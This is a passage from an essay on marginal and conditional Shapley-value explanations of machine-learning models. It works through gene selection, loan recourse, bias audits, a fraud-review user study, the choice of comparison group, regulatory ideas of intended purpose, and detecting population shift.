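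The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the gene that matters, that gene has a weight of zero and so a marginal score of zero, but the conditional rule still gives it some credit.

The advantage of the conditional scores therefore depends on the model's mistakes. If the model had been the formula that produced the responses, the marginal scores would have picked out exactly the 40 genes, and the conditional scores would have also credited genes that only correlate with them. Chen and colleagues' follow-up supports this reading. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, and its marginal scores found more of the true genes than the Lasso's had. They judged it about as effective as the Lasso with conditional scores, so for this purpose, changing the model can work as well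 as changing the scope. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

### What the loan test rewards

In the loan study, marginal scores could hardly have lost. If $f(x)$ is the log-odds of default and the test has set the features in $R$ to their means, the new log-odds are

$$f(x) - \sum_{i \in R} \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i) = f(x) - \sum_{i\in R} \phi_i,$$

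where $\phi_i$ is the marginal score. Each reset lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal score, so going through the features from the highest marginal score to the lowest gives the largest possible fall after any number of steps. Another ranking could at best tie. Chen and colleagues use essentially the same formula to explain why their result makes sense, but they still count the result as evidence that marginal scores help applicants more.

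Suppose the log-odds are $x_1 + 0.3x_3$, where $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ and $x_3$ is independent of both. For an applicant at $(1,1,1)$, the marginal scores are $(1, 0, 0.3)$ and the conditional scores are $(0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$. Resetting the two features with the highest marginal scores to 0 lowers the log-odds from 1.3 to 0. If the conditional scores are used instead, the log-odds are still 0.3 after two resets. This is a drawback for someone who can set the inputs one by one, because she wastes the second reset on $x_2$, which isn't in the formula.

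An applicant can't usually do that. The features in the study included age, which she can't reset to the average. Other changes have side effects. Suppose the log-odds of default are debt minus 0.8 times savings, both standardised, and she uses one unit of savings to pay off one unit of debt. Her lower debt reduces the log-odds by 1 and her lower savings raise them by 0.8, so they fall by only 0.2, but the test would show a fall of 1. The test best describes someone who can change a number on the form and nothing else, such as a fraudster.

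A test that changed every correlated feature along with the reset one would tend to favour conditional scores instead, but it would be no more realistic. People who own expensive cars may default less often, but buying one wouldn't make an applicant richer. The data also contained only loans the site had issued, so none of the borrowers needed advice on overturning a rejection.

### What do most applications need?

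Chen and colleagues believe that most applications call for explanations that are true to the model, while Freiesleben and König believe that most call for explanations that keep to cases where the model is qualified. Neither group counts applications to support its claim. Chen and colleagues' claim is also nearly true by definition, because it concerns applications "where the goal is to explain the model itself".

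The two claims are easier to reconcile than the rules people derive from them. Freiesleben and König advise researchers to separate what they want to explain, such as the model's prediction or the real outcome, from what they explain it by, such as the model's inputs or the real-world features behind them. Chen and colleagues' claim is about what to explain, and Freiesleben and König's is about which inputs to run the model on. Both could be right if people mostly want to know how a model's formula treats realistic cases. But neither marginal nor conditional scores measure exactly that, since marginal scores also include unrealistic cases and conditional scores can give credit to inputs the formula doesn't use.

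*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts how explanations are used, though only in business research. Of more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME, 150 had used one of them to explain a model. In 42% of those 150, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, even though software in the field mostly supplies marginal scores. Ragodos and colleagues think many of these uses were mistaken. The count also doesn't measure how often banks, hospitals or regulators need each kind of explanation.

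Later work has mostly stopped trying to decide which rule is better. In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues advocate both. They say two of the most common uses are understanding a model's formula and understanding which features are informative about its output. Gnasso likewise says that the rules measure different quantities and that neither is always preferable. He considers extrapolation a real drawback when the goal is to find which features carry information about the prediction in the population. A rule can still be wrong for a given purpose, so it helps to consider each purpose separately.

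### Finding faults

A developer looking for faults needs the widest scope, because she wants to know what the model does even on inputs nobody expected. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging because they show how the prediction changes when the developer sets a feature to a reference value.

Even the strangest marginal scores can be useful here. The property-tax score of 448 for a house with a predicted value of 6.0 would give a developer good evidence that the regression relies on huge terms that cancel out on real houses but may not on a slightly unusual one.

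Marginal values average over hybrids, so they can miss a fault that few hybrids trigger. A developer should also look at the individual hybrids with the most extreme outputs and search for failures directly. To learn which faults will affect current customers, she then has to check how often the inputs that trigger them occur.

### Contesting a decision

A rejected applicant may want to challenge a decision because the bank used wrong information about her or information it shouldn't have used. In both cases, she needs to know what the formula did with the numbers the bank entered.

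Suppose a bank records two years of work for a 40-year-old woman who has worked for twenty. The most useful comparison for her is between the model's outputs for two and for twenty years, with all her other details unchanged. She needs only the model's output for the corrected record, not an average over a population.

Errors can also produce impossible inputs. If a clerk enters thirty years of work for a 22-year-old, the conditional rule fails because there are no such people from whom to draw her other features. An explanation limited to realistic inputs would then be unavailable to her, even though she has an excellent reason to complain. Contesting a decision therefore requires the model's output on whatever the bank entered, realistic or not, and on the corrected version.

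Freiesleben and König point out that an explanation for contesting a decision should include different features from one for acting on it. An applicant can't become younger, so advice on how to get approved shouldn't include age. But if her age counted against her, that may be a good reason to object.

US lenders must send a notice giving reasons to people they refuse. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe three aims of these notices: to reveal the influence of protected characteristics, expose incorrect information, and show people how to get a better result in future. Lenders typically choose the reasons by taking the features with the highest scores from a method such as SHAP or LIME. No scope is ideal for all three aims, so a lender that sends a single list of reasons in effect favors some aims over others.

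### Acting to change a decision

For someone who wants to get approved next time, the relevant inputs are the ones she could reach. Cheon and colleagues show that a feature attribution can be a bad guide to these. In one of their examples, the most accurate model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least $60,000, which is 40 of the 160 people in the data. The average prediction is therefore 0.25, while someone over 60 with lower savings gets a prediction of 0. Knowing either her age or her savings is enough to lower the expected prediction to 0, so each feature gets a score of −0.125. She might conclude that she should save more, but the model would reject her however much she saved.

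The marginal and conditional scores are the same in this example, so changing the rule wouldn't help her. Both rules compare her with other people, including people under 60, and she can't become younger.

Cheon and colleagues propose a *responsiveness score*, the probability that a random feasible change to one feature leads to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x+a) = \text{approved} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr).$$

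The set $A_j(x)$ contains the changes that this person could make to feature $j$, together with their effects on other features. For instance, someone who keeps an account for five more years also gets five years older. As an example of the scoring, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. It would also approve her if she found a guarantor, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

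They also give an example in which a tree model trained on real credit data rejects an applicant. Each of the four features with the largest SHAP scores was either one she couldn't change or one that wouldn't get her approved if she changed it alone. Only her monthly income and whether she had multiple credit lines could have helped, and neither was among the four. This is a single case, but it shows how a bank could comply with its duty to give reasons and still mislead an applicant about what to change.

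The inputs an applicant can reach match neither the whole input space nor the training distribution. A typical 50-year-old homeowner is a realistic input, but a 22-year-old can't become one by next year. An applicant may also be able to reach a combination of features that is rare in the data. The model may extrapolate poorly there, but its output still matters to her because it will decide her next application.

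Responsiveness scores have limitations of their own. They weight every feasible change equally, so saving another $1,000 counts as much as saving another $50,000. They also measure the effect of changing only one feature at a time, so a person may score 0 on every feature even if changing two together would get her approved. Cheon and colleagues suggest a warning in such cases.

A more general reason not to use Shapley values for this purpose is that they may not show how the model's output would change if a feature changed. Under either rule, the Shapley value for a model with a single feature is the prediction minus the average prediction, so it is the same whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from its current value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader result for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Without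 strong assumptions about the data or how the model learns, nobody can conclude that these methods do better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond to changed inputs. The result applies both to advice on getting approved and to the search for features that a model relies on by mistake, which gives developers another reason to test a suspected fault directly.

### Auditing for bias

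An auditor may want to know whether a model's formula uses a protected feature such as sex, or whether the model's predictions are related to that feature. To answer the first question, she should vary that input while holding the others fixed, even if some of the resulting combinations are rare. A marginal score conveniently summarizes the effects of these changes, though she doesn't need one if she can read the formula. A score of zero doesn't prove that the formula ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

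If she wants to know how the predictions relate to sex in the population, she needs realistic inputs in their actual proportions. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional values for this in both papers, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through features correlated with it.

In the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify features that stand in for a sensitive one. An auditor can also compare approval rates for men and women, which requires no value function and is easier to explain in court. Conditional scores add an estimate of how much knowing someone's sex changes the expected prediction when some of their other features are known. But this estimate depends on which features the auditor includes, as the mortality study showed.

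Most audits probably need both kinds of evidence. In the census example, the marginal score for sex fell to zero while the predictions hardly changed, so an auditor with only one of the scores would have missed something. She also has to choose which people to compare an applicant with, and that choice can change either score.

### Learning about the world

A scientist usually cares about a model only as evidence about something else. She has good reason to keep to realistic inputs, because the data can't show whether the model is right on other inputs. If she is choosing genes for laboratory tests, conditional scores also keep correlated genes on the list. This is useful because including an irrelevant gene means one extra test, while a gene that the model happened to drop might have been the important one.

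However, an explanation can be true to the data and still mislead about causes. If one gene controls a drug response and another is only active at the same time, the conditional rule gives credit to both. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses *asymmetric* Shapley values, which average only over orders that fit a known causal structure. In the example where $f = x_1$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the ordinary conditional scores at $(1,1)$ are $(0.6, 0.4)$. If the scientist knows that $x_1$ causes $x_2$, only the order with $x_1$ first counts, and the scores become $(1, 0)$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they become $(0.2, 0.8)$, because $x_2$ then gets credit for its influence on $x_1$. The method requires causal knowledge, which may be what the scientist hoped to gain.

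Science doesn't always require the conditional rule either. Whitehouse and colleagues define marginal Shapley values for the true relationship between features and outcome as well as for a fitted model. A biologist might want the values for the true relationship. For example, two genes may always be active together in patients, but a laboratory may be able to switch one off, and she may want to know what would happen. A model trained on patients will return a prediction for this input, but she has no reason to trust it until someone does the experiment.

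Ragodos and colleagues found a problem that no choice of scope can solve. They generated data from simple linear relationships and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered each feature's effect on the outcome. The explanations typically failed to match the effects and often had the wrong sign, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent, which makes marginal and conditional Shapley values identical.

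The formula $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ explains why. Suppose each additional unit of savings lowers the risk of default by 2 points. Someone whose savings are one unit below average gets a score of +2, and a researcher might report that savings increase the risk. Dividing the score by the difference from the mean, −1, gives the correct effect, −2. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps, but they still advise researchers to use such scores only to suggest hypotheses and to test those hypotheses by other means. That also seems the right way to treat the gene ranking in Chen and colleagues' third study.

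### Do the scores help people decide?

A more everyday use of explanations is to help people review cases with a model's assistance. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether the choice of Shapley values matters for this use. Most of its researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud.

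Participants saw a model's risk score, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences based on those values, such as a note that the person's age was high. They could also look up the case's details. They then decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied which of eight kinds of Shapley values a participant saw, without changing the layout, and included reviews with no explanation for comparison.

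The table gives odds ratios with their standard errors. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision, or of a higher confidence rating, than with no explanation. The clarity ratios compare each explanation with the average explanation. The researchers adjusted for differences between participants, datasets and cases.

| How the explanation fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
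|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: all from one other case | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Each separately from its own distribution | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Uniformly from a fixed range | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| With zeros | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| With averages | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
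| From altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| From cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

None of the explanations reliably made people more accurate. Conditional values, averages and altered cases clearly made them more confident, while marginal values did not. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong, because the table shows that uniform filling had practically no effect on confidence.

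The researchers see a serious risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. There is good reason to worry about this when people become more confident but not more accurate. Direct evidence would show that people followed wrong risk scores more often when they saw an explanation. The closest result is that participants made many more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio for accuracy 0.19). This suggests that they often followed the score, but cases that mislead a model may also be hard for people.

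The study is also too small to rule out useful effects. If the reviews were evenly divided, each condition had about 415. The 95% interval for the effect of conditional values on accuracy runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so conditional values could have raised or lowered accuracy considerably.

The conditional result has another weakness. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values so that they could produce explanations quickly. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80% of the time on average for marginal values, but only 63% of the time for conditional values. The researchers attribute differences between the explanations to the definitions and not to approximation errors, which is hard to accept for the conditional explanations. If anything, the low agreement makes the result more worrying, because the explanations that most raised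 confidence often put the wrong feature first.

The study gives a bank no reason to prefer either scope for improving its reviewers' decisions, but it gives some reason to avoid conditional values until someone shows that the added confidence is justified. It is less relevant to other purposes. Freiesleben and König propose judging an explanation by how well it serves its purpose, and here the purpose was to classify a case correctly with the model's score already on the screen. The participants did not have to find a bug, spot a forbidden input or advise an applicant, and the large differences between marginal and conditional scores might matter much more in those tasks.

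## Which population counts, and what if it changes?

An analyst who knows what an explanation is for still has to choose a population. Marginal and conditional values both average over a population, and an analyst who wants to use only realistic inputs needs one to decide which inputs are realistic. At a bank, "the data distribution" could refer to at least four groups of people.

The bank trains its model on people whose repayments it has seen. These are usually only approved applicants, because someone the bank refused had no loan to default on. It then checks the model on other borrowers, perhaps from a later year, and uses it on everyone who applies. When the bank explains a decision, it compares the applicant with a group, which could be any of these groups or a different one.

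These groups can differ from the first day. Suppose the bank has never lent to anyone who had worked for less than two years. The rejected 22-year-old, who has worked for one, is then outside the training distribution, although people like her apply every week. Taken literally, a rule that limits explanations to the training distribution would leave her without one, even though the model's extrapolation decided her application. Li and Ting avoid this problem by assuming that the explained case and the training data come from the same distribution.

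### What is a model qualified for?

Freiesleben and König left open how to identify the cases a model is qualified to handle. Regulators have had to be more specific, and they start from the model's intended purpose.

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets this out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not change this definition. The article has separate terms for data used to fit a system's parameters, data used to tune it, data used to confirm its performance before release and data it receives in use. The word "population" appears only in the definition of a real-world testing plan, which must describe the test's "geographical, population and temporal scope".

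None of these definitions mentions explanations. Other parts of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require the data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the systems are meant to be used, and give people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. They don't specify which inputs or which comparison group such an explanation should use.

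US rules for high-risk medical devices come closer to naming a population. A manufacturer applying for premarket approval has to describe the condition the device is for and the patients it is intended for. A program approved for reading adults' chest X-rays is therefore not approved for infants' X-rays, even if some of the images look alike. This requirement doesn't cover explanations of the device's outputs.

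In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose brings additional uncertainty and risk. They advise banks that want to extend a model's use to consider further analysis and review their controls, and to monitor whether the model still performs as expected when clients, products or markets change. They mention explanations only as an option, listing "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model's design is sound.

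The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the agencies also withdrew a 1997 text on examining credit scoring models. The duty to tell applicants why they were refused comes from separate law.

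In practice, "qualified" mostly refers to a use that someone has written down and checked. This description can be enough to determine whether a person belongs to the population, but it doesn't provide a distribution. "Personal loans to adults living in this country" includes a 45-year-old with no credit history, but doesn't specify how common such people are. Conditional Shapley values depend on those frequencies, so an analyst has to get them from a dataset. Two banks could use the same model for the same purpose but have very different applicants, and so get different Shapley values for the same person.

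### Compared with whom?

The comparison group can reverse a score even when every input is realistic. Suppose a linear risk score falls by 0.05 for each additional thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. The Shapley value of her income is the coefficient times the difference between her income and the group's average. Against a group that averages 60 thousand, it is

$$-0.05 \times (50-60) = +0.5,$$

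and against a group that averages 40 thousand, it is

$$-0.05 \times (50-40) = -0.5.$$

Her income raises her risk score in the first comparison and lowers it in the second, although the model, her income and her total risk score are the same in both. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same values in each comparison, so choosing between the rules doesn't remove the difference. A notice listing whatever raised her risk would include income only in the first case. A bank that preferred not to mention income could compare her with the poorer group.

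The group's average is enough to calculate this score only because the model is linear. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that when a bank explains a probability instead, the group's spread also matters. Suppose the risk score is the log-odds of default, the applicant's is −2, and income is the only feature in the model. Her probability of default is about 12%. If everyone in the comparison group also earns 50 thousand, her income gets a score of zero. If half the group earn 10 thousand and half earn 90 thousand, the average income is still 50 thousand, but their probabilities of default are 50% and about 2%. The group's average probability is then 26%, so her income gets a score of −14 percentage points.

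Both signs in the income example are correct, because the two scores are answers to different questions. Kumar and colleagues draw on a review of social science research, which found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. People ask "Why P rather than Q?", and the comparison group determines Q.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) propose a procedure in which the person who wants the explanation first chooses a reference group that fits her question. For example, if a program gave a student's essay a B+, they recommend comparing it with essays that got an A− rather than with all essays. The analyst then computes Shapley values against each member of the group separately and looks at how the values vary before averaging them.

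They tried this on a LendingClub model that predicts default from five features. The borrower had a high income and a predicted risk of 0.28, too high for approval at a threshold that accepted 15% of applications. The table gives the borrower's scores against all applicants and against only the accepted ones.

| Comparison group | Average prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
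|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual comparison would mislead people into thinking credit score, income and debt ratio were unimportant for the rejection. The second comparison suits a rejected borrower better, because she wants to know what separated her from people who got a loan. But changing the comparison has only a modest effect here. Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows, and the scores had to grow overall because the difference to explain rose from 0.14 to 0.23.

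Merrick and Taly's census example shows a larger problem with broad comparison groups, which is that an average score can hide large differences within the group. The model gave a highly educated person a low probability of having a high income. Capital gains scored only −0.03 against the whole population. Merrick and Taly then grouped the population's members by the scores they produced. Capital gains scored −0.70 against one group, which made up 4.4% of the population and consisted mostly of people with large capital gains. That group accounts for practically all of the −0.03. Education scored −0.01 overall, but −0.47 against one small group and +0.08 against a much larger one, so most of its effect cancelled out.

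Scores can also be imprecise when a small sample represents a broad group. For a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly used 100 random reference cases and estimated the score for the hour of the day at −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The SHAP library limits background data to 100 rows by default, so an analyst who compares two populations with that setting may see mostly sampling error.

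Choosing a relevant reference group does not make the inputs realistic. Merrick and Taly use the marginal rule, which creates hybrids whatever the reference group is. So the analyst has to decide both whom to compare the applicant with and which inputs the model may run on. Saying that an explanation "uses the data distribution" doesn't make clear which of these she has decided.

### Rare but real people

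Averages over a population also give little weight to people who are rare in it. Merrick and Taly describe a model for a moving company that hires every man and rejects every woman. If 10% of applicants are women, the marginal score for being male is only 0.10 for a man who gets the job, because the model hires 90% of all applicants. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, the score would be 0.50, although the model discriminates equally in both pools. A rejected woman's score for sex would be −0.90 in the first pool and −0.50 in the second, so an auditor who explained only successful applications would see the smallest scores where women are rarest.

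A density cut-off, such as the one ManifoldShap can use to choose its region, is harsher because it can exclude unusual applicants altogether. At a bank with a million applicants a year, a region that covers 99.9% of them leaves out a thousand, who are unlikely to be a random sample. If recent immigrants with high incomes and no credit history make up 0.2% of applicants, the excluded 0.1% could be half of that group.

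The cut-off also depends on how the analyst measures the features. Suppose incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as they roughly do in many countries. If the analyst keeps the densest 99.9% of applicants on that scale, she excludes equal numbers of very low and very high earners. If she measures income in dollars, she excludes almost only high earners, because their incomes are spread over a much wider range. The applicants are the same in both cases, so low density alone can't justify calling someone unrealistic.

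The regulatory idea of a qualified population works better for these people. An immigrant who applies for a personal loan falls within the bank's stated purpose, even if her combination of features is rare. If the bank has too little data to know whether its model works for people like her, it should say so and still explain its decision. A density estimate can flag her case for a closer look, as long as nobody treats the flag as proof that she is outside the qualified population.

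### When impossible inputs start to occur

Some inputs will stay impossible, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of work, but others are off-distribution only because nobody has had that combination of features yet. Suppose the model from the earlier two-case example is a credit model with two yes-or-no features: whether someone has an employer ($x_1$) and whether they have a high income ($x_2$). In the training data, people had both or neither. The model returns 0 for people with neither and 1 for people with both, but it would return 10 for a high earner without an employer.

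For an employed high earner, the conditional scores were $(0.25, 0.25)$. Now suppose self-employment becomes more profitable, and 5% of applicants have a high income but no employer. Another 45% have both and 50% have neither. The average prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Among people with a high income, the average rises from 1 to 1.9, because a tenth of them now get a 10. The conditional scores for the same employed high earner become

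$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.95) + \tfrac12(1-1.9) = -0.425, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.9-0.95) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.475.$$

Having an employer used to count in her favour and now counts against her, although neither she nor the model has changed. The new scores are correct for the new population but, as with the mismatched incomes, the scores changed only after such people had applied and received absurd 10s.

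The marginal score for having an employer was −2 from the start, which would have been a reason to investigate. But marginal scores don't always give such a warning, because strange outputs at the two impossible inputs can cancel. If the model had also returned 10 for people with an employer and a low income, both marginal scores would have been an unremarkable 0.25. A developer who suspected that self-employment might grow would do better to run the model on a self-employed high earner and see the output of 10 directly.

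### Do attributions show that an input is unfamiliar?

An explanation that can't anticipate a change might still look odd when the model receives an unfamiliar input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested this on small pictures of clothing. For each picture, they explained the output of a network trained on clothing, then the outputs of networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ordinary photographs. They compared the attributions that 15 methods produced for 190 pictures.

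Many of the attributions from the wrong networks looked much like those from the right one. With integrated gradients, the average visual similarity was between 0.67 and 0.70, where 1 means identical, but the pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rank correlations were also near zero for most of the other methods, although guided backpropagation reached 0.51 in one comparison. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed that the network had not been trained on clothing.

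The low rank correlations can't serve as a warning either. Adebayo and colleagues could calculate them because they had a network trained on the right pictures. A bank with an unfamiliar applicant has no such model, and if it had one, it would use that model instead.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps. When the dogs belonged to breeds the model hadn't learned, participants advised against selling the model, but mostly because its labels were wrong, not because of the maps. This is discouraging for credit scoring, where a reviewer can't tell by looking at an applicant that a predicted risk of 12% is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently on tasks they know less about.

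Software may detect patterns in attributions that people miss. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute Shapley values for a set of familiar cases and a set of new ones, then train a second model to predict from those values alone which set a case came from. If the second model does no better than guessing, the explained model is treating the new cases much like the familiar ones. If it does better, its coefficients show which features' Shapley values have changed.

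In one simulation, the outcome was the product of two features, and their correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately detected no change in 50,000 cases, while the distributions of the Shapley values clearly differed. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a test on both features together would also have detected the change. Its more distinctive advantage is that it can ignore changes that don't affect the model. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature unrelated to the outcome, the inputs changed but the Shapley values did not.

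They also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data from across the US. California's 2018 data was hardest for the second model to distinguish from the original data and Puerto Rico's was easiest, with citizenship status contributing most to the difference. The result is plausible, but nobody knows the correct answer for Puerto Rico, and a change in the scores doesn't show that the predictions got worse. Mougan and colleagues say their method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

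The results are also weak evidence for either scope. For tree models, Mougan and colleagues used the path-dependent rule, which often behaves more like the marginal rule than the conditional one. True conditional values might more often give credit to an irrelevant feature if it were correlated with a feature the model uses. That would be a reason to prefer marginal values for this kind of monitoring.

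### Is detecting change a separate task?

A defender of the narrow scope can reply that explanations were never meant to detect changes in the population. In the self-employment example, the bank could count applicants with high earnings and no employer, which doesn't require Shapley values. The count would rise as soon as such people began to apply, and the bank could then stop the model from scoring them. The US guidance fits this division of labour, since the agencies list interpretability measures under checks of a model's design and treat ongoing monitoring separately.

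The reply is especially strong when the relationship between features and outcomes changes. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's risk of default, but the same kinds of people keep applying. The model's outputs and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, so every marginal and conditional score does too, even though the predictions are now badly wrong. Explaining the model over the whole input space wouldn't help, because its formula hasn't changed anywhere. The bank can discover the problem only by comparing predictions with actual repayments.

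Once the bank sees from repayments that its model has become less accurate, it may want to know why. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to answer this question. The players are the parts of the data-generating process that may have changed, such as the distribution of incomes or the way defaults depend on income. The value of a set of players is the change in the model's average error when only those parts change. The method therefore divides the fall in performance among these parts, rather than dividing a prediction among features as ordinary feature attribution does.

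The method needs much more information than a feature attribution does. The analyst has to know which variables cause which, because the same fall in accuracy can have different explanations. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model predicts $Y$ from $X$, and the average of both rises. The model's error grows by the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, but the change in $X$ is responsible in the first case and the change in $Y$ in the second. The method also estimates performance by reweighting the old cases, so every kind of case in the new population must already have been possible in the old one. It could handle a rise in the number of low earners, but not self-employed high earners going from none to 5% of the population, because there would be no old cases of that kind to reweight.

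Explaining and monitoring are harder to separate once the bank has detected a change, because it may go on scoring applicants from outside the population on which it checked the model. The US guidance even allows a bank to use a model before finishing its validation if the need is urgent and the bank takes more care, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. If explanations covered only the population already checked, applicants from outside it would get decisions without explanations. They need to know what the model did with their details and that the bank hasn't yet checked it on people like them. The bank has to tell them in words that it hasn't done this check, because attribution scores don't include that information.
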